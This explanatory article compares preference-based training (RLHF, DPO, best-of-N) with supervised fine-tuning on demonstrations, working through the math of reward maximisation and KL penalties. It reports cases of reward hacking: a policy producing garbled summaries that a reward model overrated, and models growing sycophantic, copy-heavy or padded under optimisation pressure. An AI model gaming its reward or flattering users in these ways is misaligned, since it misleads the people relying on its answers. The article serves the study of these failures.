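# Why training on pairwise preferences is easier to exploit than training on demonstrations

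## How demonstrations and comparisons are used in training

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates an answer by sampling one token at a time. Developers first train it to predict a very large amount of text. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further to change which answers it is likely to give. This phase is called post-training, and much of its data comes from people, as demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is an answer that somebody wrote or approved as an example to copy, without a rejected alternative. A comparison, or preference label, is a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt.

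Training on comparisons tends to make a model more useful, but it has side effects. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out that sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false, often grows during this stage, although developers run the stage partly to remove such faults. Wordiness and an overconfident tone are other common complaints. These habits raise the question of whether comparisons are easier to exploit than demonstrations, meaning that a model can more easily do well on the training signal without improving in the way its developers intended.

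Most developers train on demonstrations first, then on comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to some 33,000 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). In 2025, OpenAI described the same order of stages for ChatGPT, with fine-tuning on ideal responses from people or existing models, then reinforcement learning on reward signals from several sources.

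### Training on demonstrations

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) includes an example that shows what each method produces. The task is to summarise a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. The post is by a 20-year-old man who has his first ever date the next day, cycling to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. He is nervous and wants tips on what to bring and what to do.

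The dataset supplies a demonstration, a summary by a human writer that begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of that text given that post. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives y in reply to x. Seen in this way, as a probability distribution over answers, the model is called a policy. SFT adjusts the policy to minimise the cross-entropy loss

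−log π(y|x),

averaged over all the demonstrations. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. A token to which the policy already gives probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest terms come from words that the policy did not predict. The loss has no term for any other summary of the post. Other summaries become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one.

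Stiennon and colleagues assembled about 123,000 posts with human summaries, held out roughly 5% and trained on the rest. Their 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model summarised the beach post as a date with a girl the poster had met a few days earlier, and ended with the same two questions as the human writer, what to bring and what to do.

### Training on comparisons

Suppose the SFT model produces two summaries of the beach post. One mentions the bicycle ride and the nerves, the other leaves them out, and a rater picks the fuller one without writing anything herself. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, says the main reason for collecting comparisons is that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. He adds that developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check against, as with a poem or a tone of voice.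 Choosing between answers is also easier than scoring them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that in synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

The next step turns the choices into a score. Developers take a copy of the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train this network on the comparisons. The network is the reward model, and r(x,y) is its score for answer y to prompt x. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another is the logistic function σ of the difference in their scores, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The loss for one comparison is

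−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores the fuller summary one point above the other, the predicted chance that a rater picks it is σ(1), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the model scores it one point below, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both shift the scores after training so that human-written answers average zero. To get more comparisons from each reading, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

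These scores are less well founded than the formula suggests. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Lambert objects that the reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the rater's own culture into one number, which the developers then optimise hard. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, question what the number represents. They study comparisons between short stretches of an agent's behaviour, where the usual method assumes that people prefer the stretch that collected more reward. Human choices fit better with how far each stretch fell short of the best available decisions. When two paths collect equal reward but only one follows the best route, the usual method predicts that a person is equally likely to pick either, while Knox and colleagues expect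 the person to pick the better route. Their analysis also explains why training on the mistaken assumption still works fairly well.

With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning begins. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This stage needs no further human labels, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without ratings. The whole procedure, from the comparisons to the trained policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For the beach post, the RLHF model of Stiennon and colleagues wrote a summary that kept the bicycle ride, the nerves and the excitement, and ended with "Thanks!".

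### The KL penalty

Developers rarely maximise the score alone. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective, which the policy π should make as large as possible:

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π0).

E[r(x,y)] is the average score of the policy's answers. The base policy π0 is the distribution before preference training, normally the SFT model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far π has moved from π0. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probability, and average this over the answers that the new policy gives:

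KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)].

The divergence is in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose that only two summaries of the beach post are possible and that the base policy π0 gives each half the time. Training raises the fuller one to 90% and lowers the other to 10%. The divergence is then 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If the policy always gave the fuller summary, the divergence would be log 2, or 0.69 nats. It is larger when the policy shifts to an answer that was rare under π0. For a policy that always gives an answer π0 gave once in a hundred tries, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

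The KL coefficient β sets the price of this movement. If the fuller summary scores one point higher, the move from 50% to 90% raises the average score by 0.4. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.04 and the move pays. With β at 2 the penalty is 0.74, and the policy does better by staying where it was. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news articles, on scores that they had scaled to a variance of one. A smaller β means more optimisation pressure, that is, a stronger push towards high-scoring answers. (Shapira and colleagues write the weight as β⁻¹, so in their formulas a larger β means more pressure.)

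Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

### Best-of-N and DPO

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N, the policy draws N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimisation pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses KL divergence to measure how far this selection moves the distribution of answers. The formula is log N − (N−1)/N, which gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, about 6 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000, the largest value tried in the paper. The same KL divergence does not mean the same pressure in best-of-N and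 reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it for a given gain in score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the comparisons and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies each answer's probability under π0 by exp(r/β) and rescales the result. They then solve for the reward. An answer's score becomes β·log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)], plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and cancels out in comparisons. Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that depends on the policy alone. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO still relies on the raters' choices and on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so anything that skews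 those choices can skew the policy directly.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

The reward model is a substitute for the raters' judgement, and it can be wrong. To measure this without paying for human labels, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. They then optimised policies to maximise the scores from these other models, called the proxy reward. The large model's score is called the gold reward. Past a certain point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

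The large reward model is called "gold" only for convenience. It had itself learned from human raters and could have picked up any blind spots they had. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers only the gap between a reward model and its labels, not the further gap between those labels and what people want.

### Reward-model error and rater bias

These gaps give a policy two different things to exploit. One is reward-model error, where the reward model gives a score that the raters would not endorse. Stiennon and colleagues produced an example by optimising a policy against an early reward model until the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model reached 250. Given a post from a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the policy wrote a summary that opened "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in swearing and a plea for help. Its summaries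 of unrelated posts contained the same misspelt phrases, though they still conveyed the rough gist. Raters also compared human summaries with those from policies optimised to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

Rater bias is a real, systematic preference among raters for something other than the quality wanted. Ziegler and colleagues encountered it when they trained a policy to write summaries using 60,000 human labels. The policy copied 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts whole from the post, and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its output to the human-written summary for 96% of the Reddit posts. They also preferred a trivial baseline, the first three sentences of the post, to the human summary 97% of the time. The reward model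 accurately reflected the raters' preferences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters could work quickly by mainly checking whether sentences were copied. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying.

This case is less clear-cut than the garbled summaries because copying made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found that 26 from the copying policy were accurate, compared with 8 from the SFT model. A rater who cared most about accuracy therefore had good reason to prefer the copied summaries. Calling a preference a bias requires a standard from outside the ratings, which here was the researchers' own idea of a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues, who worked on the same task a year later, tried to prevent such disagreements between raters and researchers by giving raters detailed instructions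 and regular feedback, and by checking whether the raters' choices matched their own.

Ordinary users can supply the same kind of signal. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses to shape ChatGPT's behaviour, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in one 2025 update. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer is accurately reporting that she liked it.

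Showing raters an answer that the reward model scores highly separates the model's errors from the raters' own bias. If they reject the answer, the model mispredicted their preference, and if they choose it, any fault lies in what they favour. Some cases involve both. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer is always better. The model learns that length is good without limit, so it gives high scores to answers far longer than any rater would want. More comparisons can correct a model that mispredicts raters' preferences, but more comparisons from the same raters, under the same instructions, will only reproduce their bias more faithfully.

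Demonstrations also reflect people's tastes. If the writers pad their answers, a model trained on those answers with SFT learns to pad too. Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose among versions of their SFT model, so raters' preferences had some influence on a model that was trained only on demonstrations. The claim to be tested is therefore that comparisons push a model more strongly towards what raters favour than demonstrations do.

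## Why copying stops at the demonstrator and maximising does not

The optimal policy under the supervised fine-tuning objective is the demonstrators' distribution of answers, regardless of how raters judge those answers. The optimal policy under reward maximisation with a KL penalty is the base policy reweighted towards high-scoring answers, and the KL coefficient β controls the strength of the reweighting.

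### Where copying stops

Suppose that 70% of the people who summarise the beach post mention the bicycle ride, and that the policy mentions it with probability q. Averaged over many demonstrations, the part of the cross-entropy loss that depends on this choice is

−0.7·log q − 0.3·log(1−q).

The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5. It falls to a minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7, then rises to 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. A policy that always mentioned the ride would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to the three in ten demonstrations that leave the ride out. These losses would be the same even if every rater preferred summaries with the ride.

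The same holds for whole answers. Write p(y) for the probability that a demonstrator gives answer y to some fixed prompt. With unlimited demonstrations, the average loss is

−Σ p(y)·log π(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖π).

H(p), the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, measures how varied those answers are, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when π = p. The loss therefore rises whether the policy goes beyond the demonstrators or falls short of them. The same applies to length, because a policy ends an answer by producing an end marker, and the loss is lowest when the policy stops at each point as often as the demonstrators did.

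*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a dataset written by several experts, each equally likely to supply any given answer, and a learner that has unlimited data and can represent any distribution. If the learner minimises cross-entropy, it learns the average of the experts' distributions. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' expected scores, so it cannot beat the best expert.

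A model trained on demonstrations can still surpass its demonstrators when it is sampled at a low temperature, which makes it nearly always pick the most likely option. Zhang and colleagues trained small models to predict the moves in human chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a chosen rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature close to zero. Choosing the most likely move amounts to a majority vote among the players, which removes blunders that one player makes and most others avoid. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues link such failures to a lack of diversity in the data.

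Sampling at low temperature can amplify a habit as well as remove errors. If 60% of demonstrators open with a compliment, a policy that always picks the most likely opening will compliment everyone. But the habit must already be common among the demonstrators, and raters' preferences don't affect it.

### Where maximising stops

The KL-penalised objective is E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π0), again for a fixed prompt. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm turns it into

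−β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of π*, the objective is

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only maximiser. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives much the same proof. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, adds the condition that Z must be finite, which is always true if the scores have an upper limit. He also shows that reweighting π0 by exp(r/β), known as exponential tilting, produces a policy with a smaller KL divergence from π0 than any other policy with the same average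 score. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know π* as a Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived the same form in the 2000s, and in Dymetman's account the researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Both kinds of training fit the policy to a target distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in these terms. Supervised fine-tuning takes its target from the demonstrations, whereas reward maximisation has a target that no one demonstrated.

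Comparing two answers, a and b, shows how the multiplication works. Z cancels, which leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)]·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that a rater picks a over b. Training multiplies the base policy's odds by the raters' odds when β = 1, and by the tenth power of the raters' odds when β = 0.1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy π0 as a prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence that updates it. In this view, setting β to 0.1 is like counting the same evidence ten times.

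A maximising policy can therefore favour one answer almost every time, even if only a slight majority of raters prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine a prompt with two answers, one of which 51% of raters prefer. If the reward model captures this preference exactly and there is no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the majority's answer. With a penalty, and a base policy that gives the two answers equally often, the formula gives the majority's answer a probability of 51% for β = 1, 60% for β = 0.1 and 98% for β = 0.01. A policy that copied the raters' picks would give that answer 51% of the time.

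Xiao and colleagues think the proper goal is to match the raters' proportions. To make each answer's probability proportional to exp(r), they tried replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety. On OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, this raised perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is, where low values usually mean natural language) to about 2,300, against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. They suggest this happened because there are far too many meaningless answers, each with some share of the probability. They then restricted the method to answers that already have a reasonable probability under the base policy. The factor π0 in the formula therefore helps keep nonsense improbable, but it also preserves the base policy's leanings. GX-Chen and colleagues note that if two answers have the same score, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, however small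 β is.

### When a trait becomes more common

An answer has many traits at once, such as its length, its tone and whether it agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues worked out what reward maximisation does to any one of them. Let g(y) be a bounded measure of the trait, for example 1 if the answer endorses a user's mistaken belief and 0 if it does not. The average of g under the new policy equals the average of g·exp(r/β) under the base policy, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average gives their Theorem 1, written here with β as the penalty's weight:

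E[g] under π* − E[g] under π0 = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

Z is always positive, so a trait grows exactly when its covariance with exp(r/β) over the base policy's answers is positive. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to have larger values of exp(r/β).

A trait that covaries negatively becomes rarer by the same rule, so the theorem does not imply that preference training always makes a model more sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating models, notes that the direction of the change depends on bias in the comparisons.

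When an answer either has the trait or lacks it, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that have it. Let m1 be the average of exp(r/β) among those answers and m0 the average among the rest. The share then changes by

p·(1−p)·(m1 − m0) / Z,

which is the same as multiplying the odds of the trait by m1/m0. Suppose that 20% of answers have the trait and that each of these scores one point higher than every other answer. The share rises to 40% at β = 1 and to 99.98% at β = 0.1.

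Training can increase a trait even if raters do not care about it. If raters reward only care, but careful answers tend to be long, length still covaries with the score and grows. Some growth in a trait can therefore be a harmless side effect of better answers, and longer answers after training are not enough to show that raters like length.

#### Weak pressure

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in the trait is close to Cov(g, r)/β. For a trait that is either present or absent, the direction of the change depends only on whether answers with the trait score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if the covariance between the trait and the score under the base policy is positive when averaged over a set of prompts, the trait grows at every level of pressure up to some threshold. In the 20% example with β = 10, the approximation gives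 a rise of 1.6 percentage points, and the exact figure is also about 1.6.

The proof uses a formula that holds at any pressure. As 1/β increases, the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance between g and r under the current policy. When g is the score r itself, this covariance is the variance of r, so the average score keeps rising as β falls for as long as the policy's answers differ in score. The demonstrators' habits affect this stopping point only through π0.

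#### Rare answers with very high scores

Average scores can be misleading when the pressure is strong, because the exponential gives disproportionate weight to the highest ones. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every answer with the trait scores 1, while answers without it score 0 except for a small fraction that score much higher. Suppose half of the base policy's answers have the trait, and 1% of the others score 5. The answers with the trait have the higher average, 1 against 0.05, so light pressure favours them, and their share rises to 60% at β = 2. The share falls to 52% at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it is only 3%, because the answers that score 5 now make up most of the output.

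The opposite can also happen, when a few answers with a bad trait get extremely high scores. A trait that looks harmless on average, or under light optimisation, may then become common under heavier optimisation. If those high scores are reward model errors, the policy ends up concentrating on the wrongly scored answers.

#### A trait that never varies

If every answer from the base policy has the trait, or none does, p·(1−p) is zero and nothing changes, because reweighting can only alter the proportions of answers the policy already gives. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. When the base policy is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes, p·(1−p) is close to zero, which they say effectively eliminates the amplification.

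That is right for weak pressure, but their own formula shows that a trait with a probability "close to zero" can still become common under strong pressure. For example, a trait that appears in one answer in a thousand and adds one point to the score rises to only about 0.3% of answers at β = 1, where the pressure is weak. At β = 0.1, where it is strong, the trait rises to 96%. The formula rules out only traits that start with a probability of exactly zero, and a language model rarely gives any text zero probability. In practice, though, an algorithm can only reinforce answers that the policy produces during training, so it may never find a very rare trait.

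### The same result for best-of-N

Best-of-N reweights the base distribution in a similar way. Let U(y) be the reward quantile of answer y, the chance that a fresh answer from the base policy scores no higher than y. If y is one of the N answers drawn, it wins when none of the other N−1 beats it, and the chance of that is U(y) to the power N−1. Any of the N draws could be the winner, so the probability of y becomes

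N·U(y)^(N−1)·π0(y),

provided that no two answers tie. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) obtains the same weight. For N = 4, it is 0.5 for an answer with the median score, 2.9 for one at the 90th percentile and close to 4 for the very best.

Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues follows directly. Best-of-N changes the average of g by N·Cov(g, U^(N−1)), so a trait grows exactly when its covariance with the reward quantile to the power N−1 is positive under the base policy. This formula is exact for best-of-N, whereas reinforcement learning only approaches the ideal π*.

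Best-of-N and exponential tilting weight answers differently in two ways that matter for exploitation. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so an answer that scores 100 when the next-best answer scores 5 gains nothing from the size of the gap. Its weights also cannot exceed N, so a trait found in 1% of answers can reach at most 4% under best-of-4, however highly the reward model scores it. Under exponential tilting, the trait's share has no limit below 100%.

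The standard KL formula for best-of-N, log N − (N−1)/N, also assumes there are no ties. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far smaller. If a prompt has only two equally likely answers, best-of-1,000 almost always returns the better one, so the divergence is about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound.

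### A worked example: answer length

Answer length lets us compare the methods in words and nats. The example is an original calculation with round numbers, not one from a published experiment.

Suppose answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation (SD) of 50, both for the base policy and for the demonstrators. Let z be an answer's length in SDs above the mean, so a 250-word answer has z = 1. Raters slightly prefer longer answers, even though the extra words add no quality. Each extra SD adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning a comparison, so an answer 50 words longer than its rival has a 60% chance of winning. The reward model has learned this preference perfectly, so the reward is r = 0.4z, and all the exploitation that follows comes from rater bias.

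When the policy is trained to copy demonstrations, its mean length stays at 200 words. If the mean drifted to 220 with the same spread, the average loss would rise by 0.08 nats, and at 400 it would rise by 8 nats. Supervised fine-tuning would push the mean back in either case.

A developer could instead draw random pairs of answers, ask raters to choose, and use the winning answers as demonstrations. The longer of two random answers averages 28 words above the mean of 200, and it wins about 61% of the time. The shorter one wins often enough to cancel most of the difference, so the winners average about 209 words. If the longer answer always won, they would average 228. One round of copying cannot raise the mean above that, although repeating the procedure on the new model's answers would add more length.

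Training to maximise the reward multiplies the base distribution of z, which is proportional to exp(−z²/2), by exp(0.4z/β). The result is a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean 0.4/β SDs higher. Its KL divergence from the base policy is half the square of that shift. At β = 1, the mean rises by 20 words and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. At β = 0.1, the mean rises by 200 words and the KL divergence is 8 nats. The typical answer is then twice as long as before, a length that only about one in 32,000 answers from the base policy reached.

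The reward depends only on length, so best-of-N returns the longest of the N answers. The mean length is 251 words for best-of-4 and 362 for best-of-1,000.

| Method | Mean length (words) | KL from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 200 | 0 |
| Copying winners, 60% win rate per extra SD | 209 | 0.02 |
| Copying winners, longer answer always wins | 228 | 0.19 |
| Maximising the reward, β = 1 | 220 | 0.08 |
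| Maximising the reward, β = 0.1 | 400 | 8 |
| Best-of-4 | 251 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 362 | 5.9 |

A move to 400 words is a shift of 8 nats under both kinds of training, but it affects their objectives differently. In supervised fine-tuning, it adds 8 to the loss and brings no benefit. In reward maximisation at β = 0.1, it raises the average score by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the objective rises by 0.8. Any small enough shift also raises the objective, whatever the value of β, because the gain in score is proportional to the shift while the penalty is proportional to its square.

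The strength of the raters' bias matters less for best-of-N than for maximising the reward. If an extra standard deviation of length gave a win rate of 51% instead of 60%, the slope of the score would be only 0.04, and maximising the reward would produce a tenth of the shift. Best-of-N would still return the longest answer because the ranking would be the same.

Real scores also reflect quality, so suppose the reward includes a quality score with an SD of one point, unrelated to length. Exponential tilting then increases both quality and length, and the length shift is still 0.4/β. In best-of-4, the longest answer no longer always wins, and the mean length rises by 19 words instead of 51. A policy's answers can therefore become both better and more padded in the same training run.

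### What the calculation assumes

The formula for π* assumes perfect optimisation and a policy that can represent any distribution. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis also assumes a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons. Algorithms such as PPO only approximate π*, and stopping a run early usually leaves the policy closer to where it began. A model fine-tuned on a limited number of demonstrations may also match its demonstrators badly, and its average response length could be somewhat above or below theirs.

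The shape of the distribution is a more delicate assumption, because the result under strong pressure depends on the rarest answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts with a normal distribution and found systematic departures, particularly in the tails. If the share of very long answers fell only by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each extra SD, much more slowly than in a normal distribution, Z would be infinite for any β of 0.4 or less. No best policy would then exist, because longer answers would always raise the objective. Developers cap the length of answers, which keeps Z finite, but a policy trained in those conditions would produce answers at or near the cap.

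The straight line r = 0.4z is also least reliable for the long answers that maximising favours. Nearly all the comparisons would be between answers of 100 to 300 words, so a reward model would have almost no evidence about 400-word answers. It could keep adding 0.4 per SD after raters had tired of the padding, as in the case Gao and colleagues imagine.

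## Which part of the problem comes from the labels and which from maximising

RLHF usually differs from supervised fine-tuning in both its data and its objective. It uses comparisons instead of demonstrations, and it maximises a score instead of copying answers. If the RLHF model turns out wordier or more flattering, either change could be responsible. Developers can also use the other two combinations of data and objective, by copying the answers that won comparisons or by maximising a reward learned from demonstrations.

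| | Answers copied | Score maximised |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrations** | SFT on written answers. Stops at the writers' distribution. | Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation. Stop at the writers if the reward is refitted as the policy changes. |
| **Comparisons** | SFT on chosen answers or best-of-N winners. Moves a bounded distance in each round. | RLHF and DPO. Stop where the KL penalty outweighs any further gain in score. |

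### Copying demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning does not search for answers that raters overrate, but it has other weaknesses. The model copies whatever the demonstrations contain, including habits nobody meant to teach, and it can learn the form of a good answer without the knowledge behind it.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitations as equal or better. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. When the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning method improves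 on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

Copying worked much better on a narrow task. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled the questions in one factual test, a model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Developers have since had some success training small models on stronger models' written reasoning, although *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that small models can struggle to learn from a much stronger model's reasoning even when it is correct. ChatGPT's own training complicates the use of the 2023 experiment as evidence about demonstrations. OpenAI had trained it on comparisons, so earlier raters had probably helped shape the style that these crowd workers liked.

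A demonstration may also contain facts that the model doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the common worry that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions and varied the share of unknown facts, meaning those the model had never produced in repeated attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. This drop came late in training. When trained only on unknown facts, the model still answered 95.6% of the test questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning if training stopped at the best moment, but 55.8% if training continued until it had learned every example.

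*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this effect, with accuracy falling by about 15 percentage points on facts the model already knew. The researchers doubt that the model was copying a habit of answering regardless of what it knew, because then any unknown fact should do similar harm. To check, they taught a model the countries of invented places. Names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", caused errors about real cities, and after a million such facts accuracy had dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers instead of names, it dropped by 0 to 4 points. They conclude that new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored. Penalising divergence from an earlier version of the model reduced the original drop from about 15 points to about 2.

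A copied habit looks more likely in longer answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of one dataset that differed in how many of the factual claims the base model already knew. Every version contained the same number of refusals. They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people. A model trained only on known claims refused 214 times, and one trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims refused 13 times. In the biographies they did write, Wikipedia supported 52% of the first model's checkable claims and 40% of the second's. But the first model gave fewer correct facts overall, about 2,700 against 4,300.

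These results are compatible with those of Kaplan and colleagues, who counted only errors on questions the model could answer beforehand. A biography of an obscure person requires facts the model may never have learned, and in such cases the training data seem to affect how readily it guesses. *FLAME* (2024) had already suggested that human-written demonstrations make models more likely to invent facts in this way, and proposed replacing them with the base model's own answers. When Becker and colleagues tried this, the share of supported claims was slightly lower than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

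Training on demonstrations can also make a model sycophantic, without any preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy on three benchmarks at each stage of training three open models. Supervised fine-tuning raised the scores on two of the benchmarks and lowered them on the third. By the end of that stage, every model had reached at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore think preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. But the prompts, the answers and the objective all change from one stage to the next, so their results can't show what the same data would have done under a different objective.

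### Copying the winners of comparisons

In the length example, one round of SFT on the winners of comparisons lengthened answers only slightly. A similar limit applies to any trait when the base policy π0 supplies both answers in each pair. Write w(y) for the chance that answer y beats another random answer from π0. By the same reasoning as for best-of-N, the winners follow the distribution

2·w(y)·π0(y).

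Since w(y) is at most one, a round of copying can at most double the probability of any answer, and therefore of any trait. Copying best-of-N winners raises this limit to N times the original probability.

Repeating the procedure removes this protection. If a trait starts in 0.1% of answers and raters always prefer it, the first round raises its share to 0.2%. If the developer draws fresh pairs from the new policy each round, the share reaches 64% after ten rounds and 98% after twelve. With perfect copying and a fixed ranking of the answers, ten rounds have exactly the same effect as best-of-1,024, because each round doubles the number of original draws from which the winner is effectively chosen.

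Weaker preferences take longer to build up, in a way that corresponds closely to the KL coefficient. For small differences in score, the logistic function is nearly a straight line with a slope of one quarter. If r(y) is the score relative to the average, w(y) is then about 1/2 + r(y)/4, and

2·w(y) ≈ 1 + r(y)/2 ≈ exp(r(y)/2).

One round of copying winners therefore has about the same effect as maximising the reward with β = 2, and k rounds have about the same effect as maximising it with β = 2/k. If 51% of raters prefer one of two equally common answers, copying winners takes nearly 200 rounds to raise that answer's share to 98%, which maximising reaches with β = 0.01.

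Copying winning answers is less open to exploitation than maximising a reward, mainly because developers run few rounds of it. The source of the labels also matters. If people compare new answers in every round, they can reject answers that an earlier reward model would have overrated, so only their own biases accumulate. If one fixed reward model picks all the winners, its errors accumulate too.

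### Maximising a reward learned from demonstrations

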